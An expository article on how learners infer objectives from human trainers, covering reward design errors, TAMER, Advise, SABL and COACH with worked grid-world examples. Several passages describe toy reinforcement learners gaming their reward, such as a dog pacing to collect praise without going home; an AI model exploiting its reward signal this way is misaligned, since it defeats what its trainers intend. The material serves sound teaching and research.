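# Learning Objectives from Human Trainers: Evaluative Feedback, Demonstrations and Specification Inference

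## Learning a task from a human trainer

Learning from a human trainer is a branch of machine learning in which a program or robot, the learner, works out what to do from a person's reactions, choices or examples. The learner acts in an environment, such as a kitchen, a video game or a conversation, but isn't given a formula that scores its behaviour. The trainer has some behaviour in mind and signals it through praise, scolding, demonstrations or a preference for one attempt over another.

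In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) describe one version of the problem, in which the trainer has a target policy (a rule for acting in every situation) and gives numeric feedback while the learner acts. The learner has to arrive at that policy. The paper cites animal training as proof that this is possible, since people have used very simple positive and negative signals to teach animals to guide the blind, locate mines in the ocean and detect cancer.

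### The decision process

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Researchers describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′|s,a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s,a,s′) assigning a number to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

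A three-by-three grid illustrates all of this. A virtual dog starts in the middle of the bottom row. Home is the top right corner, and a flower bed fills the centre cell. The states are the nine cells, and the actions are single steps up, down, left and right. The transition function is deterministic, so a step right from the start always takes the dog to the bottom right corner. The reward function gives 1 for reaching home, which ends the walk, −1 for stepping on the flower bed, and 0 otherwise.

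The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts in full on the first step, at 0.9 of its value on the second and at 0.81 on the third. The return of a walk is the sum of its discounted rewards. The dog takes three steps to go round the bed by the right, for a return of 0.81, and five to go round by the left, for a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the dog goes right or left from the start with equal probability and then stays on that path. Three quantities measure how well the dog is doing.

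The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. At the start it is halfway between 0.81 and 0.66, about 0.73.

The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the dog takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)], summing over the possible next states s′.

At the start, Q is 0.81 for "right" and 0.66 for "left". V is the average of these values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action.

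The advantage is the difference between the two:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the policy achieves on average from the same state. "Right" has an advantage of about +0.08 and "left" about −0.08. Because the advantage is relative to the policy's average, it changes when the policy changes. Once the dog always goes right, V at the start rises to 0.81 and the advantage of "right" drops to zero, even though the path is as good as before.

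An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return, and here that means going right every time. A learner with a human trainer faces the same grid without the reward function. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) write the problem of learning from demonstrations as MDP\R, an MDP without the reward function R.

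### Why people do not simply write the reward

An engineer could try to write the missing reward function by hand, but for many tasks it is unclear how to begin. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. People also get rewards wrong in much smaller environments.

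In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning an hour each to train an agent in Hungry Thirsty, a task on a grid of 16 or 36 cells. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, when it is not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and the rewards for four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

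A simple reward function that gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step encodes the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants wrote something more elaborate, and 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. The failure rate depended on the layout, with 83% of reward functions valid when food and water were in adjacent corners but only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

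The researchers attribute most of these errors to participants' habit of ranking the four conditions by how good each seemed and assigning numbers to match, which about 83% of them did. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The ranking is sensible, but a reinforcement learner maximises the sum of rewards over many steps, and the best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. Doing so earns 0.3 on most steps, while walking to the food risks a run of steps at −1. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate.

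Booth and her co-authors also found overfitting, where a reward function works well only with the algorithm or settings its designer used. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and finished with one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded an earlier version that did far better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate simulation, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by the performance each produced, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07).

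This is one toy domain, and the people described as experts included seven undergraduates. A professional given a month would presumably do better. But few tasks that people want robots to do are as simple as Hungry Thirsty, and 92% of the 24 practitioners in the team's survey had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

### Signals, and what a learner can take from them

If people are poor at writing rewards, they may still be good at reacting to behaviour or showing it. The main signals are these:

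- Evaluative feedback is a positive or negative signal about something the learner has just done. The dog steps left and the trainer says "bad".
- A comparison ranks two or more attempts. The trainer watches two walks home and picks the better one.
- A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions that the trainer produces. She leads the dog home by the right-hand path.
- A correction changes an attempt. The dog heads for the flower bed and the trainer pulls it aside.

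The list could also include signals that people send unintentionally, such as facial expressions, which Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of 141 papers.

A demonstrator has to be able to do the task, which rules out demonstrating for, say, a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Even a capable demonstrator may mislead, because people often do not act the way they would like a machine to act (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). Judging a task takes less skill than doing it. Zhang and co-authors compare the trainer to a sports coach, who usually cannot match the athlete's performance but can still improve it. Comparing two attempts is easier than rating one, but each comparison provides little information. A rating provides more,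 but it is hard to give consistently because the trainer has no second attempt for comparison.

A learner can extract a policy, a reward function or a specification from any of these signals. For the dog, a policy would be "at the start, go right". A reward function would be the one above, with 1 for home and −1 for the flower bed. A specification is a set of acceptable trajectories, usually written as a logical formula or an automaton, and a trajectory either satisfies it or does not. The dog's specification might be "reach home eventually and never enter the flower bed".

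The choice between learning a policy, a reward function and a specification matters when the world changes. If a fence blocks the right-hand path, the policy leaves the dog standing at the fence. The left-hand path still earns more reward than the flower bed, and it still satisfies the specification. However, a learner with only a reward function or a specification must then find a policy that earns high reward or satisfies the specification.

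Specifications are cruder than rewards in that the three-step walk and the five-step walk satisfy the dog's formula equally, but they can also refer to the past. For example, a specification can state the rule "if the dog has been in the flower bed, it must cross the doormat before going home". No reward function over cells can express this rule, because the dog's current cell doesn't show whether it has been in the flower bed. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) call such objectives Boolean non-Markovian rewards in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. They value specifications for their well-defined rules of composition, whereas combining reward functions ad hoc often causes problems.

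### Two uses of "specification learning"

In formal methods, the branch of computer science that tries to prove systems behave correctly, "specification learning" means finding a logical formula. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) uses the phrase for Bayesian inference over formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for statements containing words like "always" and "eventually". In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) pursue the same aim with a technique from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

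Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, use the phrase more loosely. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), Joar Skalse applies it to any method for learning a statement of the goal, including inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Likewise, in the 2025 conference talk *On Specification Data*, Booth uses "specification data" to cover both the reward functions experts write and the preferences non-experts express.

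From here on, "specification inference" means finding the set of acceptable trajectories that best explains some demonstrations or labels, and "specification" on its own means such a set. "Specification learning" is broader and means learning any explicit, reusable statement of the task, whether a reward function, a formula or a written rule.

### What a signal means

A learner has to interpret its trainer's feedback, because the same signal can mean different things. Suppose a dog used to walk home straight through the flower bed, and today it goes around the bed on the left. The trainer says "good". She may be praising any behaviour that is part of what she is aiming for, in which case the left route is the correct way home. Or she may be praising improvement, in which case the dog can conclude only that the left route is better than going through the flower bed.

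An observation model settles the matter by assumption. It is a probability,

P(signal | objective, policy),

the chance that the trainer would send this signal if she had this objective and the learner currently behaved in this way. Bayes' rule then turns it into a judgement about the objective. Many methods never write the model down, but an update rule for learning from praise contains one all the same. TAMER, an early method for learning from a trainer's feedback, assumes that the learner's current policy makes no difference to what the trainer says. COACH, the algorithm of MacGlashan and colleagues, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which does depend on the policy.

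A common observation model for choices is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βu). Here u is the option's worth to the trainer, often a return, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If she compares the dog's two walks, with returns of 0.81 for the shorter and 0.66 for the longer, she prefers the shorter one about 82% of the time at β = 10 and 54% of the time at β = 1. Metz and colleagues describe a formalism that extends this idea to other signals, treating a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the trainer could have produced.

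Skalse argues that reward functions never appear directly in data, so every method must assume some link between the two, and that because this link involves human psychology, nobody should expect the assumption to be exactly right. Booth holds that the usual assumption in learning from human preferences misdescribes how people express them. Kaufmann and colleagues report a result by Milli and Dragan that a learner does worse if it mistakes a trainer who is simply doing the task for one who is acting in order to teach than if it makes the opposite mistake.

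### How the two traditions met

Training agents with rewards from people, much as one trains an animal, dates back at least to Isbell and colleagues in 2001. Work on inferring goals from behaviour began separately, with papers by Russell in 1998 and by Ng and Russell in 2000. Both influenced alignment research, where Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer and used its predictions as the reward.

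*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned that approach into a general programme for creating agents that behave as a user intends. It lists demonstrations, scores, advantage feedback and preferences among the ways a user might convey those intentions. It proposes reward modelling, in which a network called a reward model learns from human judgements what the agent should achieve, and the agent then learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. A trainer who judges outcomes does not need to know which of the agent's many actions were responsible for them.

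The programme assumes that a learner can pick up people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The team acknowledges that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions unless the user also wants an explanation. They also acknowledge that the first is uncertain, and do not claim that success is guaranteed.

Leike and colleagues give a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the learner behaves as the user intends. If H is not empty, rewarding the learner every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H is enough. But H is a set of acceptable trajectories, and therefore a specification in the narrow sense. The proof gives no method for finding H from praise, comparisons or demonstrations.

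## Treating human feedback as a reward

The simplest way to learn from praise and scolding is to use them as the reward when no reward function is available. "Good" counts as +1, "bad" counts as −1, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the sum. Isbell and colleagues did this in the early 2000s with Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online world LambdaMOO whose reward was feedback from the people there. In 2006 Thomaz and Breazeal let people train a learner in a virtual kitchen. The learner used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the action values Q(s,a) from experience, to maximise the discounted sum of the trainer's feedback and a reward from the environment. Knox and Stone (2008) point out in *TAMER* that neither learner had a model of the trainer's feedback.

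The approach can work. Pilarski and colleagues used feedback of +0.5 and −0.5 to train the controller of a myoelectric prosthesis, an artificial limb driven by muscle signals. According to Zhang and colleagues, the controller learned useful policies when the feedback was consistent and worse ones when it was not. But even consistent feedback can produce a learner that never finishes the task.

### Positive reward cycles

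Suppose the dog's path home is nine steps long. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the house, a further +5 for going in, and nothing for a step in the wrong direction. The walk home earns at most 9 + 5 = 14, or about 13.3 with a discount factor of 0.99. If the dog instead steps forward, steps back and repeats this for ever, it earns 1 on every second step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.

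A dog that maximises reward will therefore pace up and down the path and never go in. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle, a loop in which the learner gains reward on its way back to a state it has already visited. Ng, Harada and Russell analysed the problem in 1999.

The trainer can break the cycle by rewarding only arrival or by punishing backward steps, but mild punishment isn't enough. If the penalty for each backward step is 0.5, the dog still gets more reward from pacing than from going home. The penalty has to reach about 0.87, nearly as much as the reward for a forward step, before a dog standing at the door does better by going in.

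### Reinforcement or communication?

Whether this matters in practice depends on how people give feedback. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested this with a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid. A path runs from the dog's starting point in the bottom left corner, up the left side and along the top to the house in the top right. The other four cells are garden. The 39 participants, all workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, watched 24 isolated moves, each by a different dog. They responded to each move on a sliding scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

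The researchers then added up the responses along a six-step loop that goes up the path, turns right and returns to the start through the garden. The total averaged +1.20, and it was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. About nine in ten participants thought a dog would choose two scoldings followed by four praises over no feedback, so they had not assumed that dogs ignore the future.

In 2019 Ho, Cushman and colleagues published a longer study, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, which reanalysed these responses and added new experiments. They calculated the policy that would maximise reward under each participant's feedback. With a discount factor of 0.99, this policy entered a cycle for 38 of the 39 participants. To check whether the mixed scale had confused people, they had one group of 40 use only physical responses (shock, tap, rub and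 biscuit) and another group of 40 use only verbal ones. The feedback produced a cycle for 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group.

The participants taught in different ways. The 15 people in one cluster rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as expected if feedback is a message about which action is right. The 16 people in another cluster rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Ho and colleagues call this "state training". Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so they had probably understood the task.

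Feedback on isolated moves leaves out the history between a trainer and a learner, so in a second experiment 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. Unknown to them, the dog followed a script in which it improved regardless of their feedback, and on the last day it walked the six-step loop. The loop still earned +0.67 on average, though only 24 of the 37 participants gave it a positive total. When the researchers repeated this with 41 people and seven days of perfect performance before the loop, the average fell to +0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rewards for correct steps also shrank but stayed positive. These results are less favourable to the communication account, because a trainer using rewards as incentives would also phase them out.

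The third experiment is stronger evidence, because the dogs actually learned. Each of 180 people trained one of six algorithms for ten simulated days. Four algorithms maximised the feedback as a reward, and two treated each signal as evidence about the policy the trainer had in mind. People taught the whole task to the learners that treated feedback as evidence. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path but then tended to wander along it, collecting praise, without entering the house. Their trainers did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps in response, and the learners that planned ahead received slightly more of these rewards.

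All six algorithms could learn the task in simulations where the trainer rewarded arrival and punished backward steps. The learners that treated feedback as evidence again did better in two more experiments of the same size, one with virtual dogs that never explored at random and one with virtual preschool children instead of dogs.

The participants were online workers and the task used a tiny grid, and professional animal trainers might use incentives better. Still, the results suggest that an untrained person's praise is a poor reward function. People may also expect others to interpret punishment as a message. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues report that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates disapproval to work as well as a harmful one.

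### TAMER

Knox and Stone had already designed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on a different assumption about feedback, that the trainer considers an action's consequences before she judges it. If she does, the learner does not need to add up future feedback. It only has to predict how she would judge each available action and choose the one she would like best.

The learner keeps a model Ĥ(s,a) of the feedback it expects for action a in state s. In the version that Knox and Stone (2009) describe in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features, w·f, where f is a list of numbers describing the state and action and w is a list of weights. The learner repeats three steps:

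1. It collects the feedback h that has arrived since the last time step. If h is zero it skips the update, because the trainer may be distracted or may have stopped training.
2. Otherwise it computes the error h − w·f and corrects the weights: w ← w + α(h − w·f)f, where α is a small step size.
3. It takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

For example, if α is 0.1 and the trainer gives +1 for a step to the right when the model predicted 0.2, the weight on a feature with value 1 rises by 0.08. This is regression, the standard technique for predicting a number from examples.

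TAMER needs no random exploration in the tasks Knox and Stone tried. When the learner picks a bad action, a good trainer gives negative feedback until the feedback the learner predicts for that action drops below what it predicts for another, which it then tries. The exception is a task with good actions that the trainer doesn't know about.

In fast tasks there is a further problem, because people take time to react. One of the test tasks was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to climb out. The learner acts about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer presses a key, it has moved on. TAMER assumes that each signal refers to one recent action and that the delay follows a known probability density f. The credit for a time step that began t₁ seconds before the signal and ended t₀ seconds before it is the probability that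 it contains the intended action:

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₀ to t₁.

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone treat the delay as uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a signal arrives just as a time step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The learner multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, sums the results, and uses the total as f in the weight update.

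The other test task was Tetris, in which the learner chose where to place each falling piece and acted less than once a second. Nine people trained it, four of them with no background in computer science. After two practice runs, their learners cleared an average of 65.89 lines by the third game. Knox and Stone list published results for learners without a trainer, one of which cleared 5 lines by the third game and needed 120 games to reach 50.

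TAMER's peak performance was low, however. A genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate players by selection, reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, although it learned nothing in its first 500. Most of TAMER's trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the learner any further. Knox and Stone suspect that the constant step size was the main limit on performance, and add that a linear model may also have been too simple to represent a trainer's feedback.

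Nineteen people trained TAMER learners on Mountain Car, and the researchers ran Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, themselves for comparison. They tuned one version of Sarsa to do well within three attempts and another within twenty. TAMER beat the first version throughout. It beat the second for the first five attempts, then performed about equally well. Learners with the five best trainers outperformed both versions of Sarsa, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for twenty attempts.

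### Deep TAMER

Linear models need someone to choose good features, which is hard when the state is an image. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the linear model with a neural network that predicts feedback from the screen of an Atari game. They also changed how the learner handles delay. Instead of blending several time steps into one example, Deep TAMER pairs the signal with each recent step separately and weights the squared error:

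loss = w · [Ĥ(s,a) − h]².

Here w is the probability that the trainer meant this step, with the delay spread evenly between 0.2 and 4 seconds.

A network with tens of thousands of parameters would normally require far more feedback than one person can give. Warnell and colleagues reduced the amount needed in two ways. Before the trainer gave any feedback, they trained the image-processing layers to compress and reconstruct game screens, so the feedback only had to adjust the remaining layers. They also stored past feedback in a buffer and reused it at regular intervals.

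With 15 minutes of feedback, Deep TAMER learned to play Bowling better than humans, and it outscored many of its own trainers. Deep reinforcement learning methods of the time scored between 35 and 70 points out of 270 after days of training. Deep TAMER needed only a few thousand time steps and an ordinary laptop, whereas the comparison-based method of Christiano and colleagues required about 10 million steps in a simulator. However, Bowling is one game, and it may suit this kind of feedback unusually well.

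### The cost of looking one step ahead

TAMER uses a discount factor of zero. This eliminates the pacing problem because the dog expects +1 for a step forward and nothing for a step back, and it never considers what it could earn after stepping back.

This approach requires more work from the trainer. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) acknowledge in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* that the trainer has to micromanage the learner. She can't just reward it for reaching the goal and leave it to work out the route. Because Ĥ already determines which action to take in each state, it is no more useful than a policy when a fence blocks the usual path. State training also causes problems, because a trainer who praises every step on the path gives a TAMER learner no reason to prefer one direction over the other.

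A discount factor between 0 and 1 might seem a sensible compromise. In the nine-step example, any value below about 0.92 is low enough for the dog to go home, even if the trainer ignores backward steps. This may help explain why some earlier systems worked at all. When Knox and Stone studied discounting in tasks that end at a goal, they found that all five other projects they knew of had used short-sighted learners, though none as short-sighted as TAMER. The five included Isbell's project and the one by Thomaz and Breazeal.

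But a low discount factor also limits how far ahead the learner can plan. Knox and Stone therefore looked for a way to learn from human reward with a long horizon, and in 2013 they reported what they believed to be the first success, on a simple grid navigation task. Knox and colleagues still considered TAMER better than the best far-sighted methods at many complex tasks.

### Feedback as evidence about the right action

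A learner can instead treat feedback as evidence, as two of the algorithms in Ho's third experiment did. It starts with several hypotheses about what the trainer wants and updates them using Bayes' rule. In one version, the hypotheses were all 2,592 ways of assigning a direction to each of the eight cells outside the house. Praise for a step up from the start raises the probability of every policy that includes that step. Further praise for the same step raises those probabilities again, but they cannot exceed 1, so the learner gains nothing by pacing back and forth for more praise.

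Advise, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, applies this idea to one action at a time. It assumes that each of the trainer's labels, "right" or "wrong", is correct with probability C. If an action is good, the probability of receiving n "right" labels and m "wrong" ones in a given order is Cⁿ(1 − C)ᵐ. If it is bad, the probability is (1 − C)ⁿCᵐ. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is good:

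P_c(a) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), where Δ = n − m.

Only the difference between the two counts matters. If a trainer is accurate 80% of the time, C = 0.8. At the start of the walk, she has called "right" correct three times and wrong once, so Δ = 2 and the formula gives a probability of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. She has called "left" wrong once, so Δ = −1 and the probability is 0.2.

Advise can combine this with what the learner already knows from the environment's reward. Suppose that, based on its own experience alone, the dog would go left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. The algorithm multiplies the two probabilities for each action, which gives 0.3 × 0.94 ≈ 0.28 for right and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for left, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The dog now goes right about 67% of the time.

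Researchers call this policy shaping because the feedback acts on the policy rather than the reward function. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) conclude from earlier work that policy shaping performs better than adding feedback to the reward, which can prevent a learner from converging.

Advise, like TAMER, learns nothing from a trainer's silence, though trainers often stay silent for a reason. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) treat feedback as discrete messages whose meaning depends on both the trainer's strategy and the behaviour she is teaching. Their method, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), can therefore learn from her silence.

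Suppose a trainer scolds 80% of wrong actions, praises 20% of right ones, and otherwise stays silent. If an action is equally likely to be right or wrong and she stays silent, the probability that it was right is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If another trainer praises 80% of right actions and scolds 20% of wrong ones, the probability that an action was right when she stays silent is 20%.

Trainers differ in how they give feedback. Zhang and colleagues cite later work by Loftin's group, which found that some people mostly reward, others mostly punish, and some are largely inactive. They also cite an experiment by Cederborg and colleagues in which the instructions changed what trainers meant by silence, and the learner had to interpret silence accordingly to perform well.

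### What these methods assume about the trainer

Each method has its own observation model. Reward maximisation is based on the assumption that the feedback is the objective, so the behaviour that receives the highest total feedback is the one the trainer wants. Ho's experiments suggest that this assumption is usually false.

TAMER's squared-error regression amounts to assuming that feedback equals a fixed function H(s,a) plus random noise. It also requires the trainer to judge the long-term effects of each action correctly and respond within the expected delay. Advise requires less of the trainer, who only has to indicate which actions are right, but it assumes that her mistakes are independent and that she is equally reliable in every state. If she repeatedly makes the same mistake, her labels will make the learner more and more confident in the wrong action. SABL also requires a model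 of when she tends to stay silent, which must be specified or inferred.

In all of these models, the trainer's response to an action stays the same however well the learner is doing. Knox and Stone, however, expected trainers to raise their standards as a learner improved, and chose a regression method that could adapt as the feedback changed. Participants in Ho's second experiment gave the dog smaller rewards as it got better. Their ratings of its ability had an average correlation of about 0.95 with its scripted skill.

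## Feedback that depends on what the learner already does

Trainers who give smaller rewards to an improving learner may be comparing each action with what the learner normally does, or they may be tired. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked for an effect that tiredness cannot explain, which is that trainers praise or scold the same action depending on what the learner did before.

### The dog experiment

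Workers on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing green cells, in a layout much like the flower-bed grid. The researchers told them that earlier training had already made their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples. Bad dogs walked through the green cells, alright dogs took the long way round on the left, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

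Each participant then watched three walks and responded to every step on a slider, which the researchers scored from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero. The walks were scripted so that the dog's first two were bad, alright or good, depending on the condition, and its third was always alright. The researchers compared responses to the first step of the third walk, which was the same in every condition.

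| Condition | First two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to praise the dog for the step if it had previously walked through the green cells and to scold it otherwise. The improving condition differed significantly from both the steady and degrading conditions, which did not differ significantly from each other. Responses varied a lot, with standard deviations above 20 in every condition. The low mean in the improving condition implies that some participants scolded the improved dog.

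This is good evidence against the fixed response to each action that TAMER, Advise and SABL assume.

### Does the feedback match the advantage?

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage. In the flower-bed grid, walking through the bed returns −1 + 0.81 = −0.19, the left-hand route returns 0.66, and the right-hand route returns 0.81. If the dog steps left and continues round, the advantage of that first step in the three conditions is about +0.85 for a dog that used to cross the bed, zero for one that always goes left, and −0.15 for one that used to go right.

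A trainer who gave the advantage as feedback would therefore praise the improving dog, stay silent about the steady one and scold the degrading one. Participants did praise the improving dog. But they also scolded the steady dog, giving it a mean score of −18.3 where the model predicts about zero, and the degrading dog did not get the lowest score.

One possible explanation is that participants compared the dog with the behaviour they wanted. Their instructions were to get it home as fast as possible, so a step to the left was wrong whatever the dog had done before. They may have made an exception for obvious progress. Participants in the steady condition may also have lost patience, because they had seen the dog make the same mistake twice. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show whether the feedback depended on a belief about the dog's policy or on a simple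 contrast with its last walk, because the label, the examples and the first two walks all changed together.

### Fading, graded and reversing praise

Behaviour analysts, who study how rewards and punishments change behaviour, teach trainers to reduce praise as a good habit forms, to give more feedback for bigger changes, and to praise an imperfect action while it is an improvement and scold it later. MacGlashan and colleagues show that a trainer who gives the advantage as feedback follows all three practices automatically, which is another argument for the advantage model.

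Take a state with three actions whose values are 1, 2 and 3, and suppose the learner already behaves perfectly everywhere else, so that these values stay fixed. The advantage of each action then depends only on what the learner usually does in this state:

| Learner's habit | Advantage of worst action | Advantage of middle action | Advantage of best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst | 0 | +1 | +2 |
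| Always the middle | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Always the best | −2 | −1 | 0 |

If the learner always takes the worst action, the middle action earns +1 and the best earns +2, so praise is proportional to the improvement. If the learner then gradually switches from the worst action to the best, taking the best with probability p, its average is 1 + 2p. The advantage of the best action is therefore 2 − 2p, which falls from 2 to 0 as p rises. The advantage of the middle action is 1 − 2p, which falls from +1 to −1 and reaches zero when p is one half.

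Fading praise saves the trainer effort and lets her end training without announcing it. Praise for the middle action guides the learner before it has discovered the best action. MacGlashan and colleagues call this strategy policy shaping, but it is unrelated to the algorithms of that name.

A learner that assumes fixed feedback cannot interpret the reversal. If the trainer calls the middle action "right" early on and "wrong" later, Advise subtracts one count from the other and returns to even odds. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on Advise and still accumulates labels separately for each state and action.

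### From the policy gradient to COACH

COACH, which stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, uses feedback to adjust the policy directly. It comes from a standard result about policies with adjustable parameters θ. Let ρ be the expected discounted return from the start. Sutton and colleagues showed in 1999 that its gradient, the direction in which a small change to θ increases ρ fastest, is

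∇ρ = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a),

summing over states s and actions a. Here d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted.

A learner cannot try every action in every state before each update. But multiplying and dividing by π(a|s) turns the sum into an average over what the learner does anyway:

∇ρ = Σ d(s) Σ π(a|s) [∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)] Q(s,a).

Each step the learner takes now provides one sample of [∇π/π]Q. Subtracting v(s) from Q does not change the average of these samples, provided v(s) does not depend on the action. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0 and the extra term averages to 0. Choosing v(s) = V(s) replaces Q with the advantage.

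In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy and a second component, the critic, estimates the advantage from rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues replace the critic with the trainer. If she gives feedback f, the update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s).

Suppose the dog is equally likely to go right or left, and the probability of each direction is proportional to e^θ, with a separate θ for each. The dog goes right and the trainer gives +1. With α = 0.1, θ for "right" rises by 0.05 and θ for "left" falls by 0.05, so the probability of going right rises from 50% to about 52.5%. If the trainer had stayed silent, f would have been zero and the policy would not have changed.

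MacGlashan and colleagues show that this procedure converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the feedback equals Q or the advantage. The feedback only has to match one of these on average, and it can include an offset v(s) that is the same for every action in a state, so the result covers feedback that the advantage model excludes. If participants in the steady condition would have taken the same number of points off every action, their scolding would do no harm. The experiment measured responses to only one step, so it cannot show whether they would have.

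The guarantee's conditions are still hard for a trainer to meet. The advantage depends on how well the learner would do from its current state under its current policy, including any mistakes it would make later. To calculate this, she would have to "peer inside" the learner, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it. In practice she estimates it by watching the learner. She also has to get the size of each signal right, not just its sign, which is difficult with a button that only gives +1 or −1.

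### Real-time COACH

The basic update assumes that a trainer responds to every action immediately. Real-time COACH drops this assumption. At each time step the learner does the following:

1. It acts and adds up any feedback that has just arrived. The trainer can press a button several times to give a stronger signal.
2. It looks back d steps, to allow for a reaction time of about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and calculates ∇π/π for the action it took then.
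3. It adds the result to an eligibility trace e, a fading record of recent actions: e ← λe + ∇π/π. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the record fades.
4. It updates the policy with the whole trace: θ ← θ + αfe.

The learner keeps several traces with different values of λ, and the trainer chooses which one her feedback applies to, so she can praise what the learner did in the last half-second or over the last few minutes. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) contrasts the fixed lag d with the way TAMER spreads credit over recent steps.

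### Three algorithms and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER in a simulated 8-by-5 grid. The learner started in one corner and received a reward of 5 for reaching the other corner on the same edge. Entering any of the six cells between the corners gave a reward of −1, so the learner had to go around them.

A simulated trainer gave one of three kinds of feedback. Task feedback was the reward. Action feedback gave +5 for reaching the goal, +1 for any other move that matched an optimal policy, −1 for entering a forbidden cell and 0 otherwise. Improvement feedback was the exact advantage under the learner's current policy. The researchers ran each combination 99 times and compared the median number of steps to the goal.

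| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Did poorly with λ = 0; reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Action | Did poorly because of reward cycles | Did well, slightly ahead of COACH | Did well |
| Improvement | Struggled for most of training; 14% of runs still failed after 100 episodes | Did very badly at first; 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

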